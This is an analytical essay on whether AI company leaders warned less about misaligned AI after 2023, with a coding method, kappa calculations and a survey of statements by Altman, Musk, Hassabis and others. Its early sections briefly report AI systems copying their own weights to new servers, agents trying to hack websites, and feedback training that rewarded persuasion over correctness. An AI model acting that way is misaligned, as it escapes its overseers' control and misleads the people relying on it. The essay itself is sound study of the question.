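# Did AI Executives Talk Less About Misaligned AI After 2023? The Evidence and Its Limits

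## The claim and what it assumes

Leaders of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have at times warned publicly that their technology could escape human control or wipe out humanity. The warnings reached a wide audience in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May of that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By 2025, many observers thought these executives had stopped giving such warnings. Whether they had depends on what counts as a warning, whose statements are included, and which starting date is used.

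### What the warnings are about

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, a simple experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent, a program that acts on its own toward a goal, to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned to go to that location instead of collecting the coin. Misalignment can also start from the reward used in training. In another experiment the report cites, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing people that it was right, but no better at being right. The serious worry is that far more capable systems might hide what they were doing, or resist shutdown, to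 keep pursuing a goal that nobody gave them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, reserves "misalignment" for harm that an AI system causes knowingly, in a deliberately loose sense of knowing. If an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance, the paper classifies this as a mistake instead.

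Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. An example would be a system that copied itself onto computers beyond its makers' reach and kept running after they tried to switch it off. When their report appeared in February 2026, researchers had seen only fragments of this in laboratories. In one study, researchers gave a model what they presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it copied them to new servers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), published that November, reports that misaligned agents have now tried to hack government websites and outside companies. An attempt that people can detect and stop is still not a loss of control under the stricter definition, but it is closer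 to one than a minor error is.

Humans could lose control without AI being misaligned, although misalignment is the usual proposed cause and many writers treat the two as one thing. Someone might order a system to evade oversight. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted society badly enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on the capability of future systems in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), part of their reasoning was that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control.

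Misuse is harm that people do using AI. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hacker who has an AI system help with attacks on critical infrastructure. The bad intent is the user's, so fixing misalignment would not remove it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) even argue, in *Misalignment or misuse?*, that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Companies also distinguish misuse from misalignment in their public writing. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* discusses malicious individuals and then "risks that do not originate with malicious humans", which it illustrates with an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Real events may involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights.

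Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, whatever the cause. Misalignment and misuse are two possible causes. If a terrorist group used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, the catastrophe would be existential even though the AI did what its users wanted. And *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows that even an irreversible loss of control would not always lead to extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, only some of which involve people who intend harm. A speaker who gives a percentage for doom therefore hasn't said whether they fear misaligned AI or people misusing AI.

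Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some of those whom Bengio and colleagues cite find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Whether executives talked less about misaligned AI does not depend on who is right, since they could talk about it often and still be wrong.

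### The speakers

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, warned about human extinction before the company was founded. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has warned of the danger for more than a decade and has put the risk as high as 20%.

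Unlike Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has played down the danger. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was "valid" or "hysterical", he answered "more hysterical". *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, the announcement of the 2023 statement, lists executives from Microsoft and Google among the signers, "but notably not Meta". Zuckerberg's position is closer to the norm among the largest technology companies than Altman's is. The journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed their leaders' public remarks for *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024) and found that Musk was the only serving head of a Big Tech firm who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used for training large AI models, told a *New Yorker* writer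 in 2023 that the technology was "no different than how microwaves work". The claim that executives began to warn less can only apply to those who had warned before: Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and in a wider group Musk.

### The claim and its five premises

The strongest fair version of the claim is that executives who warned of AI catastrophe in 2023 said much less about it afterwards. Amodei's 25% estimate would refute a claim that they all fell silent, but a few such counterexamples cannot settle whether they said much less. "Much less" could mean that fewer of their appearances (interviews, speeches, hearings, essays or podcast episodes) contained a warning, that a smaller share of them did, or that the warnings became shorter and milder.

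The claim also concerns only misalignment talk, meaning public statements that AI itself may act against human intentions or escape human control. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in *The Atlantic*, Wong (2025) wrote that executives "moved on" and began to describe Chinese AI as a greater security threat than rogue AI. An executive who did that was talking less about misalignment but still talking about danger, perhaps as anxiously as before. For the claim to hold in this sense, five things must be true.

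1. **Listeners can identify misalignment talk consistently.** If two careful readers of one transcript disagree about whether it contains a warning of this kind, a count of such warnings mostly measures the reader. The vocabulary gives cause for concern. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and on the loosest definition a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails already qualifies. Executives' own usage is no tidier. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, spoke in May 2023 of an "existential risk" from AI, by which he meant a great many people harmed or killed, yet Lovely notes that Schmidt has consistently stressed misuse. A search for the phrase would count him among those who feared misaligned AI, and a reading of what he meant would leave him out.

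2. **The year 2023 is a fair baseline.** A baseline is the earlier period against which one measures a rise or a fall. Anyone who measures rainfall from the wettest month on record will find a drought nearly everywhere after it. If 2023 was that sort of month for AI warnings, the later drop could be perfectly real and still amount to no more than a return to normal. Altman's early warnings prove that such talk did not begin with ChatGPT. They do not show how common it was, and the size of any decline depends on that.

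3. **The talk fell in 2024 and 2025.** Observers who thought so could point to striking examples, as Lovely did with two hopeful essays that Altman and Amodei published in the autumn of 2024. An essay is one appearance, though, and its author may have said something much darker on a podcast the same month. The drop must also occur within the same people. A survey that followed Altman and Amodei in 2023 and then added Huang and Zuckerberg in 2025 would report a lower average even if none of the four had changed his habits. Statisticians call that a composition effect.

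4. **The fall lies in what executives chose to say.** Much of what they say in public is an answer to somebody's question, and interviewers may have stopped asking. A question does not guarantee an answer either: when *Good Morning America* put AI extinction to Apple's Tim Cook in June 2023, he called for regulation and left the question itself alone. After the speaker has finished, editors decide what survives. In an April 2023 interview with CBS, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai gave as the downside of AI that "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The reporter's voice-over narrowed this to control over disinformation and fake images, and the exchange went out in a paywalled extra segment, where, as Lovely remarks, it lay largely buried until the writer Jason Aten found it and wrote it up. A record assembled from such material suffers from selection effects, distortions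 that arise because some statements are likelier than others to reach print or stay in memory. It could thin out while the executives themselves went on as before.

5. **The fall lasted.** A dip of a year or two would be a different finding from a lasting change of message. By September 2026, at any rate, Altman was warning in public that humans might lose control of the future to AI, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) recounts. That cannot undo a decline in 2024 or 2025, but it does bear on whether anyone should still describe the executives as silent.

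The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. A decline can't be measured unless talk about misaligned AI is identified consistently. If only the baseline is wrong, the decline is still real but no longer remarkable. If interviewers and editors account for the change, the decline is evidence about journalism rather than about the executives.

### Why people care about the answer

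People treat AI executives' words as evidence about AI. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* complains that the founders of AI companies told the public their product could replace people or do worse, and now seem baffled that the public believed it. People also treat the executives' supposed silence as evidence, and have drawn two different conclusions from it.

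One explanation, which Lovely thinks possible, is that the executives changed their minds as they watched AI develop. If they became less afraid after careful thought, that would be a modest reason for others to worry less, since these executives see unreleased systems before anyone else does.

The other conclusion is that the executives never meant the warnings, so their 2023 testimony was worth little from the start. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published on 30 May with the first news of the statement, already raised the possibility of a marketing ploy. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* presents the warnings as a way to shift attention from the harm that AI products do now to threats that may never arrive. A later silence seems to confirm this suspicion, because a company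 would be expected to drop a sales pitch once it had served its purpose.

If AI executives did go quiet about misaligned AI, they may have changed their minds, or their earlier warnings may have been insincere. They may also have been as frightened as before and decided to keep it to themselves, so the silence alone cannot show which explanation is right. But the first two inferences also assume that the executives really did go quiet. Suppose nearly every interviewer asked about extinction in 2023 and hardly any did in 2025. An executive who was sincerely afraid, kept the same views, and answered honestly whenever asked would then leave the same record that people now read as a change of heart or an admission of bad faith.

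## What counts as talk of misaligned AI, and how to count it

A reader has to record more than whether an executive gave a warning, because an executive who stops giving warnings may have changed his mind or may no longer be asked about the subject. Researchers who study speech and text call this kind of classification "coding." They write the rules beforehand so that a second reader can code the same transcript and compare answers.

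### A coding rule

For each remark about harm from AI, a coder answers five questions.

1. Who is speaking? The coder records a named person and uses only that person's words. When the CBS voice-over narrowed Pichai's remark about losing control to disinformation, the narrowing was the reporter's, so it doesn't affect how the coder classifies Pichai.
2. What harm does the speaker describe? Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put loss of control among the malfunctions and effects on jobs among the systemic risks, so a speaker can move from one to the other without sounding any less worried.
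3. Who or what causes the harm? It may be the AI itself, a person using it, both, or something else, such as a race between companies. The speaker may also leave the cause unstated. Shah and colleagues offer a simple test: in misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI is.
4. Did somebody ask? In February 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about AI going wrong in a way that ended humanity. Nadella replied that "runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem", according to the transcript that Lovely reproduces. That is misalignment talk, but the interviewer brought it up. The coder also notes whether the question named the danger, as this one did, or only asked what worried the speaker.
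5. How grave is the harm? Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, distinguish three degrees that work as a scale. At the bottom are events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. In the middle are events that do great damage and are hard, though possible, to contain. At the top are permanent catastrophes such as extinction.

A remark counts as misalignment talk if the speaker treats it as a real possibility that AI itself will act against human intentions or escape human control. A denial does not count, though the coder should log it. Altman gave one in December 2024, when a Fox News interviewer asked him about AI making its own decisions and telling humans they were no longer in charge. He said that this didn't seem to be where things were heading.

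Coders will often struggle to identify a cause. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 published frameworks and classified most of them by cause. It attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. The remaining fifth or so named no clear cause, or described harm that arose from people and AI together. Specialists wrote those descriptions to classify risks, and an executive answering a question on stage will probably be less careful.

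A scale of severity also works better than a single threshold for "loss of control", because published definitions disagree about where the threshold lies. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, control is lost when humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues also require that there be no clear way to regain control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, covers a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. If an executive mentions that a model edited some files it was supposed to leave alone, he has described a loss of control under the bill's wording but not under Bengio and colleagues' definition. With a scale, the coder can record the remark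 as the mildest degree of misalignment talk and keep it distinct from warnings of extinction.

Speakers often don't say what would cause the danger they describe, so a coder should keep two tallies. The strict tally includes only remarks in which the speaker makes clear that the AI itself is the problem. The loose tally adds grave remarks in which the speaker gives no cause but could well mean misaligned AI. If only one tally declines, the reason may be a change in how explicitly executives spoke.

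### Hard cases

The extinction statement of May 2023 belongs in the loose tally because its single sentence does not say how extinction might come about. The preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, refers only to "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organization's director, Dan Hendrycks, came closer to naming a cause, listing malicious use among the immediate risks and adding that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence". But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the sentence, not his comments on it. Signatures should have their own column, separate from interviews and speeches, because a coder who enters the statement once for each of the three men would add three warnings to the 2023 total from one document.

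Altman's remark that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" is harder to classify, though journalists still quote it as a plain warning. He made it at a public event in January 2023, and the quotations here come from a machine-made transcript, StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023). An audience member had asked for his best and worst cases, and "lights out" was his worst. He immediately added that, in the short term, he was more worried about "accidental misuse". He began to describe somebody getting hold of something very powerful, but broke off to say that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He said that traditional AI safety thinkers reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they imagine what advanced AI will be like. He then said that it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety and alignment work.

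Headline writers read this in different ways. PC Gamer's *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out for all'* attributes the catastrophe to misuse. The headline of Bove (2023), *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*, gives "lights out" as the result if AI "goes badly" and does not mention misuse. That June, Fortune (2023) quoted the "lights out" sentence and the misuse sentence together in a list of Altman's worries.

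PC Gamer's headline merges two things that Altman kept apart. He described misuse as his short-term worry, which suggests that the worst case was either something else or further away. But he never said that AI itself would cause it, and his one comment on an AI's motives was a denial. That denial doesn't rule out misalignment, since a misaligned system doesn't have to be evil; the agent that ignored the coin had no ill will. "Accidental misuse" is also unclear, because misuse in Shah and colleagues' sense is deliberate. If someone gives a powerful system a harmless instruction and it does something terrible that nobody wanted, that fits the definition of misalignment better than that of misuse. Altman didn't finish the sentence, so we can't tell whether he meant this. The remark was prompted and of the highest gravity but gave no cause, so it belongs in the loose tally and shouldn't be presented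 as a clear warning about misaligned AI.

Amodei was much more explicit in October 2023. Asked for his probability of doom, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25%. He said this figure covered four causes: a fault in the model itself, misuse by people or states, conflict that AI might set off, and a society unable to cope. The answer qualifies for the strict tally because it names a fault in the model. But the percentage does not measure his fear of misalignment alone, because he did not break it down by cause. If he later gave a lower figure, he might have become less worried about any of the four.

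Jokes need to be marked separately. In 2015, Altman said that AI would probably end the world but produce great companies first. Fortune judged the remark "at least partially in jest," while Capital Brief quotes it as an example of his candor. Altman named no cause, so the remark could count only in the loose tally, and a coder can run that tally with and without jokes to see whether they change the result.

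Executives also mention alignment as work to be done. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, for example, Altman makes solving it the first step of a plan. Mentioning a task like this counts as a warning only if the speaker says what happens if it fails. The essay barely qualifies for another reason, because Altman also writes that a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm when multiplied across hundreds of millions of users. The coder records the essay as misalignment talk, but rates it well below the top of the scale. A simple yes-or-no count would give it the same weight as a prediction that AI will kill everyone.

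Warnings about jobs are easier to classify if the coder ignores how alarming they sound. Lovely points out that the only risk Altman named in a September 2024 essay was the effect on employment. If employers buy AI to replace workers and it does so, it is doing what its users intended. Warnings about this therefore aren't misalignment talk and belong in neither tally.

### Count, rate and intensity

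Once the coder has sorted the remarks, misalignment talk can be measured in three ways. The count is the number of appearances that include any such talk. The rate is the share of all appearances that include it. Intensity is how grave the talk is and how long it lasts.

The count of warnings and the rate of warnings can move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an executive makes 20 appearances in one year and warns about misaligned AI in 10 of them. In a later year, when he is much more famous, he makes 60 appearances and warns in 15. The count has risen by half, while the rate has fallen from 50% to 25%. A news report could accurately say that he was warning more often or that he had become half as likely to mention the danger in a given appearance.

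The count is the better guide to how many warnings the public had a chance to hear, but the rate is more useful for testing the claim that executives went quiet, because a busier schedule alone can raise the count. Intensity can fall while both stay the same. An executive might warn in 10 of 20 appearances in both years, but spend ten minutes on human extinction each time in the first year and one sentence on unreliable chatbots in the second. Most people would say he was warning less in the second year.

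Coders can also use rates to test whether a decline happened because interviewers asked less often. Suppose an executive never raises the danger himself but warns of it half the time when asked (these figures are also invented). In one year, interviewers ask in 16 of his 20 appearances and he warns in 8. In a later year, they ask in 4 of 20 and he warns in 2. His overall rate falls from 40% to 10%, but his rate in the appearances where he was asked is 50% in both years, so his own behavior hasn't changed. Coders can detect this only if they record the questions.

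### When the mix of speakers changes

A composition effect can be large. In another invented example, one group of executives makes 40 appearances a year and warns in half of them, while a second group never warns. In the first year the second group makes 10 appearances, so the combined rate is 20 warnings in 50 appearances, or 40%. In a later year the second group makes 60 appearances while the first group again makes 40 and warns in 20. The combined rate halves to 20 in 100, or 20%, although neither group's own rate has changed.

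This composition effect is a practical risk because many prominent technology leaders seldom warned about AI to begin with. Lovely's collection includes a December 2023 statement by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, that AI tools were much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. If a survey samples whoever is talking about AI, and people like Bezos talk about it more each year, the average rate of warnings will fall.

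The remedy is to calculate a rate for each person and compare it only with that person's earlier rate. An analyst who needs a single figure for the group should use the same people every year and give each the same weight throughout. In the invented example, the rate for the executives who warn would then be 50% in both years.

Sorting people into those who warn and those who don't is no substitute. Four months after his remark about runaway AI, Nadella told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly matches the full range of human abilities). Someone who read only the later interview would have classed him as a person who never warns.

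### Agreement between coders

All of these figures depend on coders who apply the rule in the same way. To check, two people can code the same material separately. Suppose that they read 100 statements and decide whether each is misalignment talk, with these invented results:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Coder A: no | 7 | 65 | 72 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

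They agree on 85 statements of 100, which sounds impressive. But most statements are not warnings, and two people who both answered "no" most of the time would agree often even if they never read a word. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the coders would agree if each answered at random but said "yes" as often as before. Both would say "yes" with a probability of 0.28 × 0.27, or about 0.08, and both would say "no" with a probability of 0.72 × 0.73, or about 0.53. The sum is about 0.60. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

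Whether 0.62 is good enough depends on what someone wants to conclude. The overall rate hardly depends on who does the coding, since Coder A would report 28% and Coder B 27%. The coders differed more on individual statements. At least one of them said "yes" to 35 statements, but both said "yes" to only 20 of those. It would therefore be unwise to base a claim about one executive on three or four remarks coded by one person.

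Disputed statements make a trend less certain. Here the rate is 20% if only statements that both coders accepted count, and 35% if one coder's "yes" is enough. If the same figures for a later year were 5% and 15%, the rate would have fallen however the disputes were settled, because even the higher later figure is below the lower earlier one. If the later figures were 15% and 30%, they would show a real fall only if the coders had applied the same standard in both years. They might not have, because a coder who has read that executives went quiet may judge a remark from 2025 to be milder than the same words from 2023. Removing names and dates and shuffling the transcripts helps, although a mention of the latest model will often reveal the year.

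A study that uses published categories still needs such a check. Slattery and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users can reliably sort new risks into their categories.

Kappa tends to drop when the thing coders are looking for becomes rare. Suppose that in a quiet year both coders say "yes" to 4 statements, both say "no" to 86, and they disagree on the other 10, with each coder saying "yes" to 5 of them (these figures are invented too). They now agree on 90 statements instead of 85, yet kappa falls from 0.62 to about 0.39. This can happen even when the coders are just as careful as before, because when there are few real warnings to find, a few mistakes make up a large share of the statements they flag. If executives did go quiet, a lower kappa for the quiet years would not by itself mean that the coding had become careless. Anyone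 who publishes a kappa for each year should print the full table next to it.

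## What executives said before ChatGPT

Sam Altman published a detailed warning about misaligned AI in early 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT. He was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist.

### Altman in 2015

Altman gave the warning in two blog posts. The first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, opens by claiming that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A US senator put that sentence to him at a hearing in 2023. Altman meant the threat that could do the most damage. He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

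Altman argues that a machine could wipe people out without being evil. A system pursuing some unrelated goal might do so because it "simply doesn't care about us much either way", and most goals require resources that humans are using. He compares this to washing our hands, when we bear the bacteria no ill will but don't want them in our way. Developers usually give a program a "fitness function", a measure of success that it tries to maximize. Somebody might one day choose survival and reproduction as that measure, but even if nobody did, staying in existence would help a system achieve many other goals. Altman adds that programs often satisfy their fitness function in ways nobody predicted, which he learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory.

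Altman was much less sure about timing. Most people in the field thought such a system was many years away, and he found it hard to say whether it would take ten years or a hundred. But he warned that progress could look slow and then suddenly speed up once software began to improve itself.

In the second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asks governments to regulate the technology and says the United States would need a new agency to do it. He distinguishes the danger that malicious people might use a powerful system to wreak havoc on financial markets or air traffic control from the danger that a system might act unpredictably by itself, which he calls the "accident" case. To prevent accidents, regulators could require companies past a certain point to work on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of their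 code to outside review. Altman doubts that these measures would stop anything except accidental errors.

He also wanted the first superhuman system to have built-in rules requiring it to do no harm to humanity, to detect rival systems without acting against them, and otherwise to have no effect on the world. He admitted that nobody knew how to build in such rules. Under the rest of the plan, companies would periodically show regulators their current capabilities, groups that complied would receive research funding, and work would begin on how people could live alongside such systems. He wrote that a good outcome was possible, but "in my opinion it is not the default case".

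Both posts belong in the strict count of misalignment talk because Altman raised the subject himself, made clear that the AI could be the cause, and described the worst possible harm.

Altman's best-known remark of 2015, a joke about great companies and the end of the world, is harder to use. He made it in June, when Mike Curtis, Airbnb's vice president of engineering, interviewed him on stage at a company conference. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm says we're in...*, reported the interview for Business Insider under a headline about a financial bubble and listed Altman's "most choice thoughts." The joke appears among lines about nuclear power and quarreling co-founders. Weinberger left out whatever question came before it, so a coder can't tell whether anyone had asked about danger.

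More seriously, Altman said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. In *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Galef (2015) noted that $100 billion was about ten thousand times the size of the institute's own grant program. Galef took the remarks to be about AI whose values differ from ours. Given the blog posts, Altman probably did mean that, but the joke itself stays in the loose tally.

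### Musk and Zuckerberg

Elon Musk's warnings came slightly earlier. In October 2014, while running Tesla and SpaceX, he told an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He was answering an audience question, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He compared AI developers to a man in a story who summons a demon, sure that he can control it, and finds that he can't. The remark counts in the strict tally because the comparison is about losing control.

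This was a small part of an 80-minute session, according to International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola*. But Musk had raised the subject unprompted that August, when he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Altman's first post praises the same book.

Mark Zuckerberg, who ran Facebook, gave his "more hysterical" answer in February 2016 to Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer. Lovely reports that Döpfner had used the word "hysterical" in his question. Zuckerberg argued that machines serve people by default and would continue to do so "unless we really mess something up". He compared people who worried about AI to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. People built planes first and worked on flight safety afterwards, he said, and nobody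 would have built one if safety had come first. *Mark Zuckerberg 'very concerned' about ISIS threats* (CNNMoney, 2016) covers the same interview.

The disagreement resumed in July 2017. Musk, by then also co-chair of OpenAI, called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", and a viewer asked Zuckerberg to respond. Fortune (2017) reports that he called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" negative and "pretty irresponsible".

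They had also argued in private. Lovely quotes Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* on a dinner at Zuckerberg's house, where Facebook's researchers tried to talk Musk out of his fears. Musk repeated his public arguments, and some of those present still couldn't tell whether he believed them or was posturing.

### The people who were building AI

Unlike Altman and Musk, Demis Hassabis was running an AI laboratory at the time of these first warnings. He had co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and he was much calmer in public. In *Google's Demis Hassabis*, Kamal Ahmed of the BBC recounts asking him in 2015 about the fears that Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had raised. Hassabis thought there were "valid concerns" that people should already be debating, decades before any system was powerful enough to worry about. But he thought it was much too early to consider regulation,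 while Altman asked for a new agency that same year.

The BBC's headline was about the misuse of AI. Hassabis did say that irresponsible use could do harm, but he described his own worry as "unintended things - something you might have missed", which he contrasted with people deliberately building systems to control weapons. A coder working from the headline would record misuse, but the full answer is closer to misalignment. Hassabis didn't say how bad the unintended things might be, though, and some could be ordinary mistakes.

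Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, had been far more pessimistic in 2011, when he answered a blogger's written questions about the risks of AI. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* places the interview a year after the company's formation. Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked about the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction, he distinguished extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI from extinction at some point in the next million years. He put the chance of the first at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said that nobody had a good estimate. The business press later quoted his statement that human extinction would probably occur eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but left out his distinction between the two time frames.

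Four years later, Legg co-wrote a milder text, a short essay for the website Edge titled *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015). They called safety and ethics an important topic, but wrote that human-level AI was not around the corner and that reality was "not so extreme" as the doomsday images in the media. Legg may have become less worried, but the circumstances could also explain the milder tone. He was writing with two colleagues for a general audience, as an employee of Google, and nobody had asked him for a probability of extinction.

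Mustafa Suleyman, the third author and DeepMind's head of applied AI, was more dismissive when he spoke alone. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2015, he called existential risk "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues", as Business Insider's *Google* (2015) reported, and compared AI to washing machines and tractors. *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* (Confino, 2023) reported that he was still making the same complaint in September 2023.

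Press coverage can easily alter a record like this, as two accounts of the 2015 talk show. Allen's *Google Scoffs at Artificial Intelligence Scarmongering* reports that Suleyman called the fear that AI might subjugate humanity "preposterous". In a fuller account carried by the website Madan, he used that word, his harshest, for spending time on consciousness and robot rights, though he clearly thought little of the doomsday talk too.

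DeepMind's founders took the danger more seriously than these remarks suggest. According to the account on Madan, they also made an ethics and safety board a condition of selling the company to Google. Legg told Time that he often talked explicitly about the risks of highly capable AI to see how people reacted, and that many found the idea "completely bonkers". Those conversations were misalignment talk of a sort, but they weren't public, so a count of public statements would leave them out.

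Dario Amodei left less of a public record from this period because he was a researcher little known outside the field. Altman's second post ends by thanking seven people for reading drafts of both posts, including "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)". In 2016 Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper about machine learning systems that cause unintended harm. The paper is good evidence of what he was thinking about, but it differs from an interview with a chief executive, and Amodei did not become a chief executive until Anthropic was founded in 2021.

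### From 2017 to 2022

Quotations as graphic as those of 2014 and 2015 are harder to find from the next few years, though the 2017 quarrel is one exception. In another prominent statement, in 2018, Jeff Bezos, who then ran Amazon, said that the idea of an AI overlord that "subjugates us or kills us all" was overhyped. His remark is in Lovely's collection and counts as a denial.

OpenAI's Charter, also from 2018, warns that the development of highly capable AI could become a race that leaves no time for adequate safety precautions. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building such a system first. A coder would record the Charter separately, as with the 2023 extinction statement, because it is a company document rather than the statement of a single executive. Altman wrote the 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything"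 himself, but it is mainly about what happens to wages and wealth when AI can do most jobs, and it proposes taxing companies and land so that everyone gets a share. Economic concerns like these belong in neither tally.

The best single piece of evidence from these years is a long public conversation between Altman and the economist Tyler Cowen in January 2019, when Altman led both Y Combinator and OpenAI. The full transcript is in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019). Most of it has nothing to do with AI, but Cowen did bring up the danger. He referred to the "odd sort of event" that OpenAI was "directed at preventing" and asked how Altman could tell whether his money and time there were well spent.

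Altman rejected the description, saying that OpenAI was more concerned with making a good event happen than with preventing a bad one. He called this the most important thing to work on, and said it included making AI safe and making sure that "we retain autonomy". He said parts of it were scary, but the upside was "unbelievable". Later he told an audience member that he hoped OpenAI would learn "to tell the positive AI story, not the negative one". He hinted most strongly at danger when he answered another question from the audience, saying that humanity would get to decide only once how to build something smarter than itself, so "you better have gotten it right". He didn't say what would happen if humanity got it wrong. The appearance might just qualify for the loose tally, though it was much less intense than the 2015 posts.

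Cowen gave Altman an opening in 2019 and Altman used it to talk about benefits, so a lack of interest from interviewers doesn't explain his hopeful message. He also brought up AI several times in answer to questions about other subjects, such as schools or housing. At least on that evening, almost four years before ChatGPT, he was choosing to be hopeful. If he often spoke this way between 2017 and 2022, then his warnings in 2023 were a departure from his usual message, and his optimism in 2024 was partly a return to it.

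One transcript can't establish that he did. Most of Altman's audiences in these years probably wanted to hear about start-ups. The Twenty Minute VC, a venture capital podcast, introduced him in January 2018 as the president of Y Combinator first and the co-chair of OpenAI second. A search for famous quotations will miss whatever he said about AI on programs like that, whether it was alarming or dull. To find out whether he said less in these years, a researcher would have to list his appearances, including those that never made news, and code all of them. Until someone does that, the gap can be explained about as well by fewer of his remarks being recorded as by his saying less.

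### What the early warnings can prove

The coding rule sorts the main early statements as follows.

| Date | Speaker and post at the time | Did somebody ask? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | Yes | Strict tally, gravest level |
| October 2014 | Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | Yes | Strict tally, gravest level |
| Early 2015 | Altman, president of Y Combinator (two posts) | No | Strict tally, gravest level |
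| June 2015 | Altman, same post (conference) | Unclear | Loose tally, possibly a joke |
| June 2015 | Suleyman, head of applied AI at DeepMind | No | Denial |
| 2015 | Hassabis, head of DeepMind | Yes | Borderline, gravity unstated |
| February 2016 | Zuckerberg, head of Facebook | Yes | Denial |
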